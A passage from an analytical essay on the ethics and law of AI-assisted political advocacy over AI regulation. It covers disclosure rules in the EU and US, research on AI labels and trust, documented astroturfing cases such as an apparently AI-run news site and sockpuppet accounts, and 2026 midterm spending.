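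A strict identity check can lose almost as much information as fake letters do. Suppose that the public opposes a rule and 20 real people write, 14 against it and six in favour. On the earlier assumptions, their letters favour the correct conclusion by about 880 to 1. If a campaign adds 180 fake letters of opposition, and the official knows what proportion are fake, all 200 letters together favour it by only about 22 to 1. A perfect check would remove every fake, but if it also led half of the real writers on each side to give up, the remaining ten letters would favour it by only about 30 to 1. The official would be hardly better off than if she had left the fakes in, and she would not hear from ten of the people who wanted to comment.

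Requiring people to prove they are human could give an official's office a misleading picture of public opinion if it deterred one side more than the other. On AI restraint, for example, people who distrust technology companies may be the least willing to upload a passport or scan their faces. The office could then receive fewer letters supporting a pause than people wanted to send, and mistake the effect of the requirement for a lack of public interest.

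Contacting senders is gentler, and it worked in North Carolina because the commissioners wrote back about the issue itself. But an agency that discards every comment whose sender doesn't answer would be treating silence as proof of forgery. The nurse who works nights might sleep through a call about her letter, and the agency would have no more reason to count it than the comments of the 167 people who never answered the check in Southern California.

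## Whether disclosure makes AI-assisted advocacy acceptable

Disclosure places the burden on the campaign, whereas checks on who sent a letter place much of it on constituents. The campaign already knows whether it used AI, who paid and who chose the message, and disclosing all three removes most of its opportunities to deceive people. However, many rules require disclosure only of AI use, which does the least of the three to address critics' objections.

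### What each fact tells the audience

The critics objected that AI-scaled advocacy can falsify the number of supporters, hide who is speaking, replace citizens' reasoning and give more influence to those with more resources. No single disclosure addresses all four objections.

| What the campaign discloses | False numbers | Hidden speaker | Replaced reasoning | Influence follows resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
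| AI use | Helps a little, by warning that varied wording took no effort | Does not help | Admits the problem without fixing it | Does not help |
| Funder | Does not help | Helps partly, though the funder may not have chosen the words | Does not help | Shows the inequality without reducing it |
| Director | Helps, if people can tell which messages belong to the campaign | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |

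An MP can't tell from a truthful AI disclosure whether letters were written independently or came from one organiser. Suppose the MP receives 3,000 letters in favour of an AI pause, and each ends, "I used AI to help me write this." That would be true if 3,000 people had read the news, worried, and each asked a chatbot for help. It would also be true if one organiser had written a single instruction, had software word it 3,000 ways, and got 3,000 supporters to press "send".

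If the organiser's name appears on every letter, the recipient's staff can group the letters, read the argument once and count the supporters. They still have to trust that the supporters exist, and they don't know how many people the organiser asked. Three thousand letters would be impressive if the campaign had asked 4,000 people, but would be a response of 0.6 per cent if it had asked half a million, roughly the number the gas heater campaign contacted. A campaign that wants its letter count to show how much support it has should therefore say how many people it approached.

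Knowing who funded a message helps people judge it, because someone with money at stake has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts. But the funder may not direct the campaign. A foundation may pay for a restraint group's letter-writing tool and never see a letter. AI also makes funding rules easier to escape, because they usually apply only above a certain level of spending, and a campaign that uses AI may need less than that. For example, the student who submitted 7.7 million net neutrality comments had no industry funding to disclose.

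Disclosing the three facts does not make a supporter think about the letter she sends. Whether she does depends on how the campaign designs its tool. An AI label can also be unfair to a careful supporter, because it puts the nurse who dictated her own reasons in Polish in the same category as someone who approved a stranger's text without reading it.

### Labels and persuasion

A campaign might leave out an AI label because it expects the label to make its message less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. GPT-4o wrote messages supporting four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and social media platform liability. Each participant read one message, which was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy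 expert, or left unlabeled.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding an AI label made almost no difference (0.11 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the unfavourable end of that range, the label would have reduced the effect by less than a fifth. About 95 per cent of participants who saw the label believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

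Gallegos and colleagues tested AI under favorable conditions. They chose policies on which people had weak opinions, called the model an "expert", and corrected the factual errors in its messages by hand. Older participants still reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. None of the messages warned people about AI, and the researchers expect a larger penalty if AI writes in a more personal, human-sounding way, as it might in an emotional appeal for a pause.

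Still, the result weakens the practical excuse for hiding AI use, at least for factual arguments. Leaving out the label also didn't convince most readers that a person had written the message. Among those who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written it, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

The same result suggests that labels are unlikely to give voters the protection from AI persuasion that some regulators hope for, though voters may still have a right to the information.

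### Trust in the person who admits it

People may accept an argument and still think less of whoever used AI to make it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use.

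Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss mainly to lower perceived legitimacy. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured opinions about a policy rather than trust in its advocates. A restraint group may lose little by labelling a single advertisement, but it may lose more if it needs an MP to keep taking its calls. However, Schilke and Reimann studied workplaces and investments, where people often pay for someone else's effort and may feel cheated if a machine supplied it. Their findings may not apply as well to MPs, who don't pay constituents to write to them.

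The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a single line and a detailed account of AI use in news articles. Trust and subscriptions fell with the detailed account, while the single line did about as well as no disclosure. Readers also checked sources most often after the detailed account, which is arguably the purpose of disclosure. With only 40 participants, the study is a weak basis for a rule, but it gives campaigns some reason to put a short label on the message and the details one click away.

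### When silence pays

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use. A campaign therefore has to weigh the certain, moderate loss of trust from disclosing (*d*) against the larger loss it would suffer if someone exposed it (*e*). If the chance of exposure is *p*, a campaign that stays silent loses *p* × *e* on average, so one that cares only about its own standing will keep quiet whenever *p* is less than *d*/*e*.

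Suppose disclosing AI use reduces the audience's trust by 18 per cent, as it did for the investment firms, and being exposed for hiding it reduces trust by 30 per cent, an invented figure. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60 per cent. A volunteer who sends a single letter runs almost no risk of exposure, because nobody can reliably tell from the text that AI wrote it. If she discloses it, she loses trust that a less honest volunteer would keep.

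A big campaign is harder to keep secret because any participant can talk. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing the app to a reporter, the chance that at least one does so is 2 per cent with 20 participants, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. At these figures, silence is no longer the better choice once a campaign has a little over 900 participants. Outsiders can also expose a campaign, as the Los Angeles Times did when it used public records to trace the gas heater emails.

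This gives large campaigns a selfish reason to be honest, but exposure may come too late, and a group that exists only to win one vote may not care what people think of it afterwards. If a restraint group hides its use of AI and a reporter finds out, MPs may also become suspicious of every other restraint group, including those that disclosed everything. Because the group that hid its use bears only part of the loss, it will take more risks than the movement as a whole would want.

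A legal duty to disclose could correct this if someone enforced it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that tools such as AI detectors could make the threat of exposure credible. Payment records and campaign instructions would be better evidence of AI use in letters than the wording.

### European law

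Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it works. The Act gives some duties to providers, who supply AI systems, and others to deployers, who use them for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity.

Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must label deep fakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it.

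The exception for reviewed text makes sense for an ordinary article. If a restraint group's staff check an AI-drafted page about computing power and publish it under the group's name, readers know who is responsible for mistakes. Kunst and colleagues worry that a cyborg propaganda operation could use the same exception by having human editors review its posts, even if they might make only light changes.

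The final guidelines make that harder. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary, a cursory check is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after a human approves it. A supporter who approves a post with two taps probably hasn't reviewed it closely enough. But if she is expressing her own opinion in her spare time, she may not be a deployer at all. The organiser looks more like one, because the Commission's test is who takes responsibility for deciding to use the AI system and for how it is used. Courts have not yet settled such cases.

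Even if the organiser put an AI label on every post, Article 50 would not require it to tell readers who was directing the campaign. Stephenson Harwood notes, as a partial exception, that an AI agent acting autonomously must say on whose behalf it is acting. An agent that phoned a politician's office for a restraint group would therefore have to name the group, while a human supporter reading out the same words would not.

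Systems on the EU market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but the labelling duties for deployers already apply. Text that AI generated before August needs a label if someone publishes it now, unless the exception for human review covers it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

A separate law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, has applied in full since October 2025. It covers paid messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections, so an issue campaign can fall under it. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or law it concerns. An accompanying notice gives the amounts spent and the source of the money.

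An advertisement asking people to support a bill that caps computing power would almost certainly count as political advertising under the EU regulation. A general warning that AI is dangerous might not, if it had no connection to any proposed law. The regulation also leaves unpaid citizens free to express their own views. An organiser whose volunteers send thousands of private letters may therefore not have to disclose any use of AI or who funds and directs the campaign, even though EU law can require a paid advertisement to disclose all of this.

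### American law

The United States has no general federal law requiring political messages to disclose AI use. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists who contact federal officials to register and name their clients, but it does not require this of firms paid to get the public to contact those officials. A company or a restraint group could therefore spend millions of dollars generating letters to Congress about AI without registering for that work. A lobbying reform bill would have narrowed this gap, but the Senate removed the provision in 2007.

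Federal election law requires many advertisements about candidates to state who paid for them. It generally does not cover advertisements that promote a bill and mention no candidate.

Disclosing who funded a message can matter more than disclosing whether AI was used to make it. In 2022, John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi to tease his opponent in a video. The payment wasn't clearly disclosed, according to *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (Austin, 2026). Polizzi is a real person, so an AI label would have been irrelevant. Only California and Texas require creators to say when a political campaign has paid them, and in August 2026 California was considering fines for those who don't.

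*Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* (Tani, 2026) describes two federal bills that Senator Adam Schiff announced in July 2026. One would require labels on some posts that political committees pay influencers to make, and the other would prohibit fraudulent AI-generated misrepresentation of candidates or committees. Neither would have much effect on a restraint group that pays an influencer to talk about legislation, unless the group were a political committee.

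States have gone further on synthetic content, and courts have blocked some of their laws. California passed three laws in 2024, which *Don't California My Arizona* (2026), an opinion article in the National Law Review, compares with Arizona's. AB 2355 requires political committees to put a disclaimer on advertisements that contain AI-generated content. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content around elections.

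In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal district court struck down AB 2839 because it discriminated based on content, viewpoint and speaker and restricted protected speech. The court also ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling on AB 2655 was under appeal in July 2026.

The case arose from Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which a synthetic version of her voice ridiculed her. AB 2839 allowed parodies that carried a label, but in an earlier ruling the court found that a label of the required size would have filled his screen. A disclosure rule can therefore silence a speaker without formally banning the speech.

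Arizona's main disclosure rule is narrower. It applies to deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire and parody, and fines offenders $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. The National Law Review article presents this as a constitutional model. The rule would probably hold up better in court, but it barely affects issue campaigns, and a well-funded group could treat such small fines as part of its advertising budget.

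### Margaret McIntyre's leaflets

American courts are wary of compelled disclosure partly because of a case about leaflets opposing a school tax. Margaret McIntyre wrote the leaflets on her home computer and handed them out at public meetings in Westerville, Ohio, in 1988. After a school official complained, the state's elections commission fined her $100 because some of the leaflets lacked her name and address, which Ohio law required.

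The US Supreme Court sided with her by seven votes to two in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and said people may have good reasons to leave their names off political writing. They may fear retaliation from an employer or an official, or want readers to judge the argument without prejudice against its author. Ohio said it needed the rule to prevent fraud, but it already had laws against false statements, and this rule also applied to leaflets that were true.

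Some restraint advocates clearly have good reason to stay anonymous. An engineer at an AI company who thinks her employer is being reckless could lose her job for saying so in public. Rich and powerful people can often cope with publicity better than she can. If every letter or leaflet had to carry its author's name, officials might never hear from the people who know most about the danger. A small group that had to name all its donors could lose those who work in the technology industry.

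Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, thought that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier because nobody has to answer for it. The way McIntyre signed some of her leaflets supports his view. She used the name "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which made one woman sound like a group. This did little harm when she was handing them out in person, but with a language model she could have written thousands of messages, each signed by a different invented parent.

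The engineer's case supports withholding her name much more strongly than it supports pretending to be many people. A rule could therefore let her write under one pseudonym but forbid her to use fifty.

The ruling also concerned one person's leaflets, and the Supreme Court has been more willing to let governments require disclosure of large political spending. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements but left room for exemptions where disclosure would probably expose a group's donors to threats or reprisals. A sensible rule for AI-powered campaigns would likewise apply only above some level of spending or volume and allow donors in danger to ask for an exemption.

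An AI label doesn't identify anyone, so it threatens anonymity less than the other two disclosures do. But if officials trust labelled letters less, the label will most hurt people who can't write a good letter without help. Requiring campaigns to disclose when they direct mass mailings would spare these people, because the duty would fall on the organiser.

### One advertisement under two sets of rules

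Suppose an AI restraint group called the Pause Fund buys a thirty-second podcast advertisement. Its staff write a script for a fictional nurse, and software generates a warm voice to read it. The nurse says, "I'm a nurse, and I'm frightened of what's coming," then asks listeners to tell their representatives to vote for a bill capping the computing power used to train AI.

**In the EU**, the group probably has to label the voice as a deep fake, even if it doesn't imitate a real person. The Commission's final guidelines also cover "plausibly existing subjects", such as a frightened nurse, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. The case for a label would be weaker if the software read the script as an ordinary narrator. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the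 guidelines treat an AI image of a product as a deep fake if it could mislead people about the product, but not an image of a real product against a harmless AI background. A narrator is more like the background than an invented witness is, because the witness is part of what the advertisement is selling.

The label must be audible when listeners first hear the voice. A hidden mark in the file is not enough. The group probably can't claim the lighter rules for fiction, because the European Commission gives priority to the informative side when content mixes information with creative elements. If an advertising agency made the advertisement and decided on its own to use AI, the agency would have to provide the label instead, because the Commission says that a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

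Because the advertisement concerns a bill, the political advertising regulation also requires the group to identify itself as the sponsor, name anyone who controls it, and publish what it spent and where the money came from. The group might struggle to run a similar advertisement on the biggest platforms, since Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in 2025 in response to the regulation.

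**In California**, AB 2355 probably doesn't apply to the Pause Fund's ad. The law covers only committees as the state defines them, and a group doesn't usually become one by asking people to support a bill in the legislature. Under that law, the Fund could let listeners believe the nurse is real. If it ran the same ad for a ballot measure proposing the cap, it would probably be a committee, and would have to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" and name its main funders.

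State lobbying rules may still require the group to report what it spends on urging people to contact legislators, but that report won't reach a podcast listener. SB 1159, which Governor Newsom signed in September, doesn't help the listener much either. It bans AI impersonation only in dealings with government agencies (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026, published before the signing), and the invented nurse speaks only to the public. The Pause Fund would probably break the law if it sent a state agency a letter in the nurse's name.

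A fair campaign would not use an invented nurse as its speaker. An AI label wouldn't make her acceptable, because listeners could still assume that software was reading a real nurse's words. The campaign could instead interview a real nurse and have her approve the script. If she fears her employer, the campaign can protect her with a synthetic voice and say that it has changed her voice and withheld her name.

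It could then end the advertisement with one disclosure that works in both places: "An AI voice read a real nurse's words. The Pause Fund made this ad, and Maria Keller paid for most of it." At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, this takes almost nine seconds, more than a quarter of the advertisement. The EU's rule on first exposure would require moving the sentence about the AI voice to the beginning. To fit the disclosure, the group could buy a slightly longer slot or cut some of its argument.

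The rest can go on a web page, including the full list of large donors, the instructions the group gave the AI, and sources for every factual claim. If the advertisement directs people to a letter tool, the group should also tell representatives how many people heard it. An MP who receives 300 letters could then see whether the Pause Fund had reached 2,000 listeners or two million.

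## Who gains when both sides can use the same tools

The Pause Fund's honest advertisement uses nearly nine of its thirty seconds for disclosure. An industry group that opposes the bill and hides its use of AI would have all thirty for its argument. An advocate who sees the same disadvantage across thousands of letters and posts may decide that her side can't keep holding back.

### The parity argument

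She argues that opponents of regulation use AI to make their campaigns cheaper or more persuasive, so if restraint advocates abstain, officials will hear more and more from their opponents. Unlike the argument from stakes, this one doesn't assume a looming catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous could accept it because they want both sides to get a fair hearing.

The argument justifies some responses much better than others. If an industry group drafts its letters with AI, a restraint group can reasonably do the same. But if the industry group invents a reporter, a restraint group that invents another deceives readers, sources and officials, who did nothing wrong, and does nothing to the people responsible. The second deception would also add to the harm of the first, because officials would learn less from both sides, as in the net neutrality dispute.

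Even the case for open use depends on the factual claim that opponents of regulation gain a real advantage from AI, and the record of what they have done is mixed.

### A news site without reporters

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called "Michael Chen" asking him to comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen worked for a news site, The Wire by Acutus, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, whose article *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes what he found. It appeared in Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies. The Midas Project is a party to this dispute, and Johnston says the political network he was investigating had also attacked him through an anonymous account.

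Acutus began publishing on 29 December 2025 and produced 94 articles in less than four months, without bylines or named editors. An AI detector, Pangram, classed 69 per cent of them as fully AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so. The site's own code was stronger evidence, since detectors can be wrong. It contained a field for background for AI to use in writing a story, a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", and several references to an "AI interviewer". A public database recorded each article's automated review. Someone typically resolved all the flagged problems within 44 seconds and published the article about ten seconds later. The software still rated 42 of the 94 articles overall as needing revision.

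Johnston infers that software wrote to Calvin, based on the written-only interview, the references to an interviewing agent, and the lack of any trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus. The code doesn't prove this, and a person could have sent the email under a false name, but Johnston is probably right. Either way, Acutus misled people who took it for ordinary journalism. One of them, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists.

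The evidence of who paid was much weaker. Johnston suspected Leading the Future, a super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation of AI. About 15 per cent of the articles concerned AI, and their arguments resembled the network's. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, had shared Acutus articles and was a source in one. Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* also describes close ties between Targeted Victory and the network. But consultancies have many clients, and Acutus also published favourable articles about drug makers, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates, so these links can't show who commissioned the articles on AI.

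Leading the Future's reply partly confirmed the suspicion. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the network said it had never heard of Acutus and did not use it, but that a third-party vendor apparently had used it. The network said it had ended that vendor's contract. It is still unclear which articles the vendor was responsible for, or whether anyone at Leading the Future knew.

Johnston's article also calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". OpenAI rejects that label and says that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave the network $25 million in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his four funders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received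 money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's donation. His message is better evidence of how the network's staff see OpenAI than of a payment by the company.

Hardly anyone read Acutus. Johnston found only four links to it on X, all from fairly obscure accounts. But it could still do harm without an audience. For one article, Acutus reported contacting every listed client of an AI safety advocate's video production business to ask whether they would keep working with him. The site also gave AI crawlers broad permission to read its pages, so its operators may have hoped chatbots would repeat its articles.

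### Bought supporters and a false opponent

Most of the other tactics on record needed money more than AI. Build American AI said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March 2026 on advertisements that collected sign-ups and drew 10 to 12 million views. If the advertisements produced the whole list, each supporter cost a little over a dollar, and one view in every 20 to 24 led to a sign-up. Leaders of the network later claimed nearly a million names.

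Plenty of the people on the list are probably real, but Transformer doubts that many are strongly committed. Some may have misunderstood what they were joining, because one advertisement said that Congress "must act now", while the group's template letter asked legislators to remove unnecessary regulations. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", though he has an obvious reason to belittle it. Even a list of weakly committed people can be useful in politics. The cryptocurrency industry built a similar one before the 2024 elections, which let it talk about what "crypto voters" wanted instead of what a few executives did.

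Build American AI also paid influencers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported this in WIRED after the campaign tried to recruit her. Marketing agencies offered creators sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of the WIRED investigation, describes an earlier phase in which lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, with 1.4 million followers, labelled her post as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. When The Insider looked later, she had added a mention of her partnership with Build American AI.

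A larger operation may have served both sides, though very unequally. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced shortened links on X to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up they generate. It found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles in at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry or attacked regulation, and some called OpenAI and Anthropic "woke". Three were cautious about AI or sympathetic to AI safety, but nobody has identified who paid for them, so they don't show that a restraint group hired the firm. The evidence of payment comes mainly from the tracking links, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

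*A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston in the newsletter User Mag, first reported on two X accounts that pretended to disagree. "Doomers are dumb" started in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and at first posted ordinary jokes. That October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning publicly, the account turned to AI and began arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", an account supposedly run by a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day.

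Matching dates can't show who ran the accounts. But Transformer reports that Build American AI admitted in June 2026 that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. The admission doesn't establish who approved the posts. One of them, according to Obsolete, was an image of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", which Jonathan Doomer posted two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes "false-flag calls for violence". But that advocacy group is campaigning against the super PAC, and the rifle post is more a menacing image than an explicit call to attack anyone.

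A fake advocate can do more damage than an open critic because the public may blame real advocates for what the fake one says. Restraint groups can't solve this problem by avoiding AI or by using it. None of the reports shows that AI wrote the two accounts' posts, and one person with a phone could have run both. The documented cases give the parity argument less support than they first appear to, because only Acutus clearly depended on AI, and it had almost no readers.

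### Money in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the main network opposing AI regulation spent less than its rival, Public First, although people who make the parity argument usually assume that opponents of regulation are richer. The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First's figure is self-reported.

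| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The Bores race is more informative. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. The result depended on more than the two networks' spending.

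The AI company Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By September the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", which Transformer finds hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $380 billion valuation. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. PauseAI therefore can't assume that Public First's spending will help its cause. The candidates Public First helps elect may support safety testing and transparency rules but vote against a pause.

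Leading the Future announced far more money than it spent. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million. A July copy of Citation Needed's tracker of election filings showed $75.8 million across the network's three super PACs. Money held by Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, could explain some of the gap. Announced money can also frighten politicians even if the group never spends it.

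Both networks mostly withdrew after the primaries, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, published a few days before the vote, which found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general elections. One exception was the $4.8 million that committees close to the industry spent on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Smaller groups spent money on the other side, including Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger safeguards and spent over $1 million against two candidates who both lost, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes.

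Much of this money wasn't spent on persuading anyone about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Messages like these may earn a politician's gratitude, but the gratitude doesn't always last. McAdams later called for federal guardrails on AI. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

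### Who can get the tools

Cheap AI helps small groups with some tasks. The New York Times found at least 304 fake pro-Trump influencers on TikTok in early 2026, and the co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each of their posts cost between $1 and $3. He thought one person could run the whole operation, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. At those prices, a volunteer group with $3,000 could publish at least 1,000 posts. But the newspaper found no comparable network on the left. When both sides can afford a deceptive tool, the side with fewer scruples will still use it more. (TikTok said the accounts were spammers chasing views, not a covert political operation.)

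Producing posts is only one cost, however. Platforms and audiences decide whether anyone sees them, and a rich campaign can buy advertising to make sure people do. Build American AI got a list of contacts for half a million dollars and can now approach them again almost for free. Since tailoring an argument to the individual adds little to its effect, such data is probably more useful for finding willing people than for wording messages to them. PauseAI could build a list the same way, but it would first have to raise the money.

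AI companies have another advantage if they choose to campaign directly. They can use a model before they sell it, and they can train it to be more persuasive without asking anyone's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this later training can matter more than computing power. This helps small groups slightly, because they could train a free model themselves if they had someone with the skill to do it. But doing so would be inconsistent for people who worry about manipulative AI.

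### When the regulated company writes the rules

A restraint group that rents its AI must also follow the provider's rules. Johnston reports that OpenAI prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Taken literally, such a rule could stop a restraint group from using ChatGPT to ask Congress for limits on OpenAI. It might also cover the ChatGPT prompt that Tax Research UK offered readers for writing to their MPs, if a constituent's own letter counts as lobbying.

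There are good reasons for a rule like this. A company that let anyone run political campaigns through its models would face complaints from every side, and some users would certainly create fake citizens. As written, the rule also applies to the industry's allies. Johnston suggests that Acutus may have used OpenAI's models, but gives no evidence of which model it used.

Honest groups are the easiest to catch. If a restraint group names itself, publishes its prompts and says which model it uses, as a fair campaign should, the provider needs only a few minutes to find a breach of its rule. A contractor who runs a fake news site through an ordinary business account gives the provider much less evidence. So even a provider that enforces its rule in good faith would tend to punish the more open groups.

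OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI banned. Stopping covert foreign campaigns is a legitimate aim, and few restraint advocates would object to it. But the bans also show that an AI company can examine what its customers write about AI policy and cut off their access. An American group that drafted its campaign plans with ChatGPT would be exposing them to a company it wants to restrain.

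In June 2026, OpenAI also published standards for how others should conduct political advocacy on AI, including avoiding astroturfing. Transformer points out that Build American AI admitted to the sock puppet accounts within days. OpenAI says it has no control over the group, so it could do little more than disapprove. It has much more control over its own product, where it can close a critic's account immediately, than over a super PAC that its president helps to fund.

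The same worry applies to Anthropic, which funds the other side. If Anthropic suspended an industry group for using Claude to write letters against a safety bill, the group would reasonably ask whether Anthropic's $40 million in donations influenced the decision. The remedy should therefore not depend on which company is more sympathetic to restraint. Providers could ban specific conduct, such as inventing constituents, instead of banning advocacy. They could also publish how many political accounts they close on each side of the AI debate and let an outside body hear appeals.

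Until then, a restraint group can protect itself by running its own model or by keeping its tool compatible with several providers. Both options take staff time, which is scarcest in small groups. A group that runs its own model also loses the provider's checks on misuse and has to supply its own.

### A model of influence

A calculation shows how much a restraint group might lose by abstaining from AI. Suppose each side's effective effort is its budget multiplied by the effectiveness of its methods, and its share of influence is its effective effort divided by the total for both sides. If advocates have a budget of 1, opponents have a budget of 3, and neither uses AI, advocates have 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent, of the influence. Now suppose AI triples the effectiveness of whoever uses it.

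| Who uses AI | Advocates' effort | Opponents' effort | Advocates' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Only opponents | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Only advocates | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Both sides | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Each side does better by using AI whatever the other does, but when both use it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and only the AI's sellers benefit. Both sides could save money by agreeing to abstain, but neither could check that the other was keeping its promise, and groups outside the agreement would ignore it.

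Advocates also risk exposure, which may lead people to discount their messages. If exposure removes a fraction *d* of their effectiveness, their effort falls to 3 × (1 − *d*). When opponents already use AI, advocates do worse by using it than by abstaining only if this is less than 1, which happens when *d* is more than two thirds. Advocates still have 14 per cent if people discount the messages by half, but if people discount them by 80 per cent, advocates have 6 per cent and would have done better to abstain.

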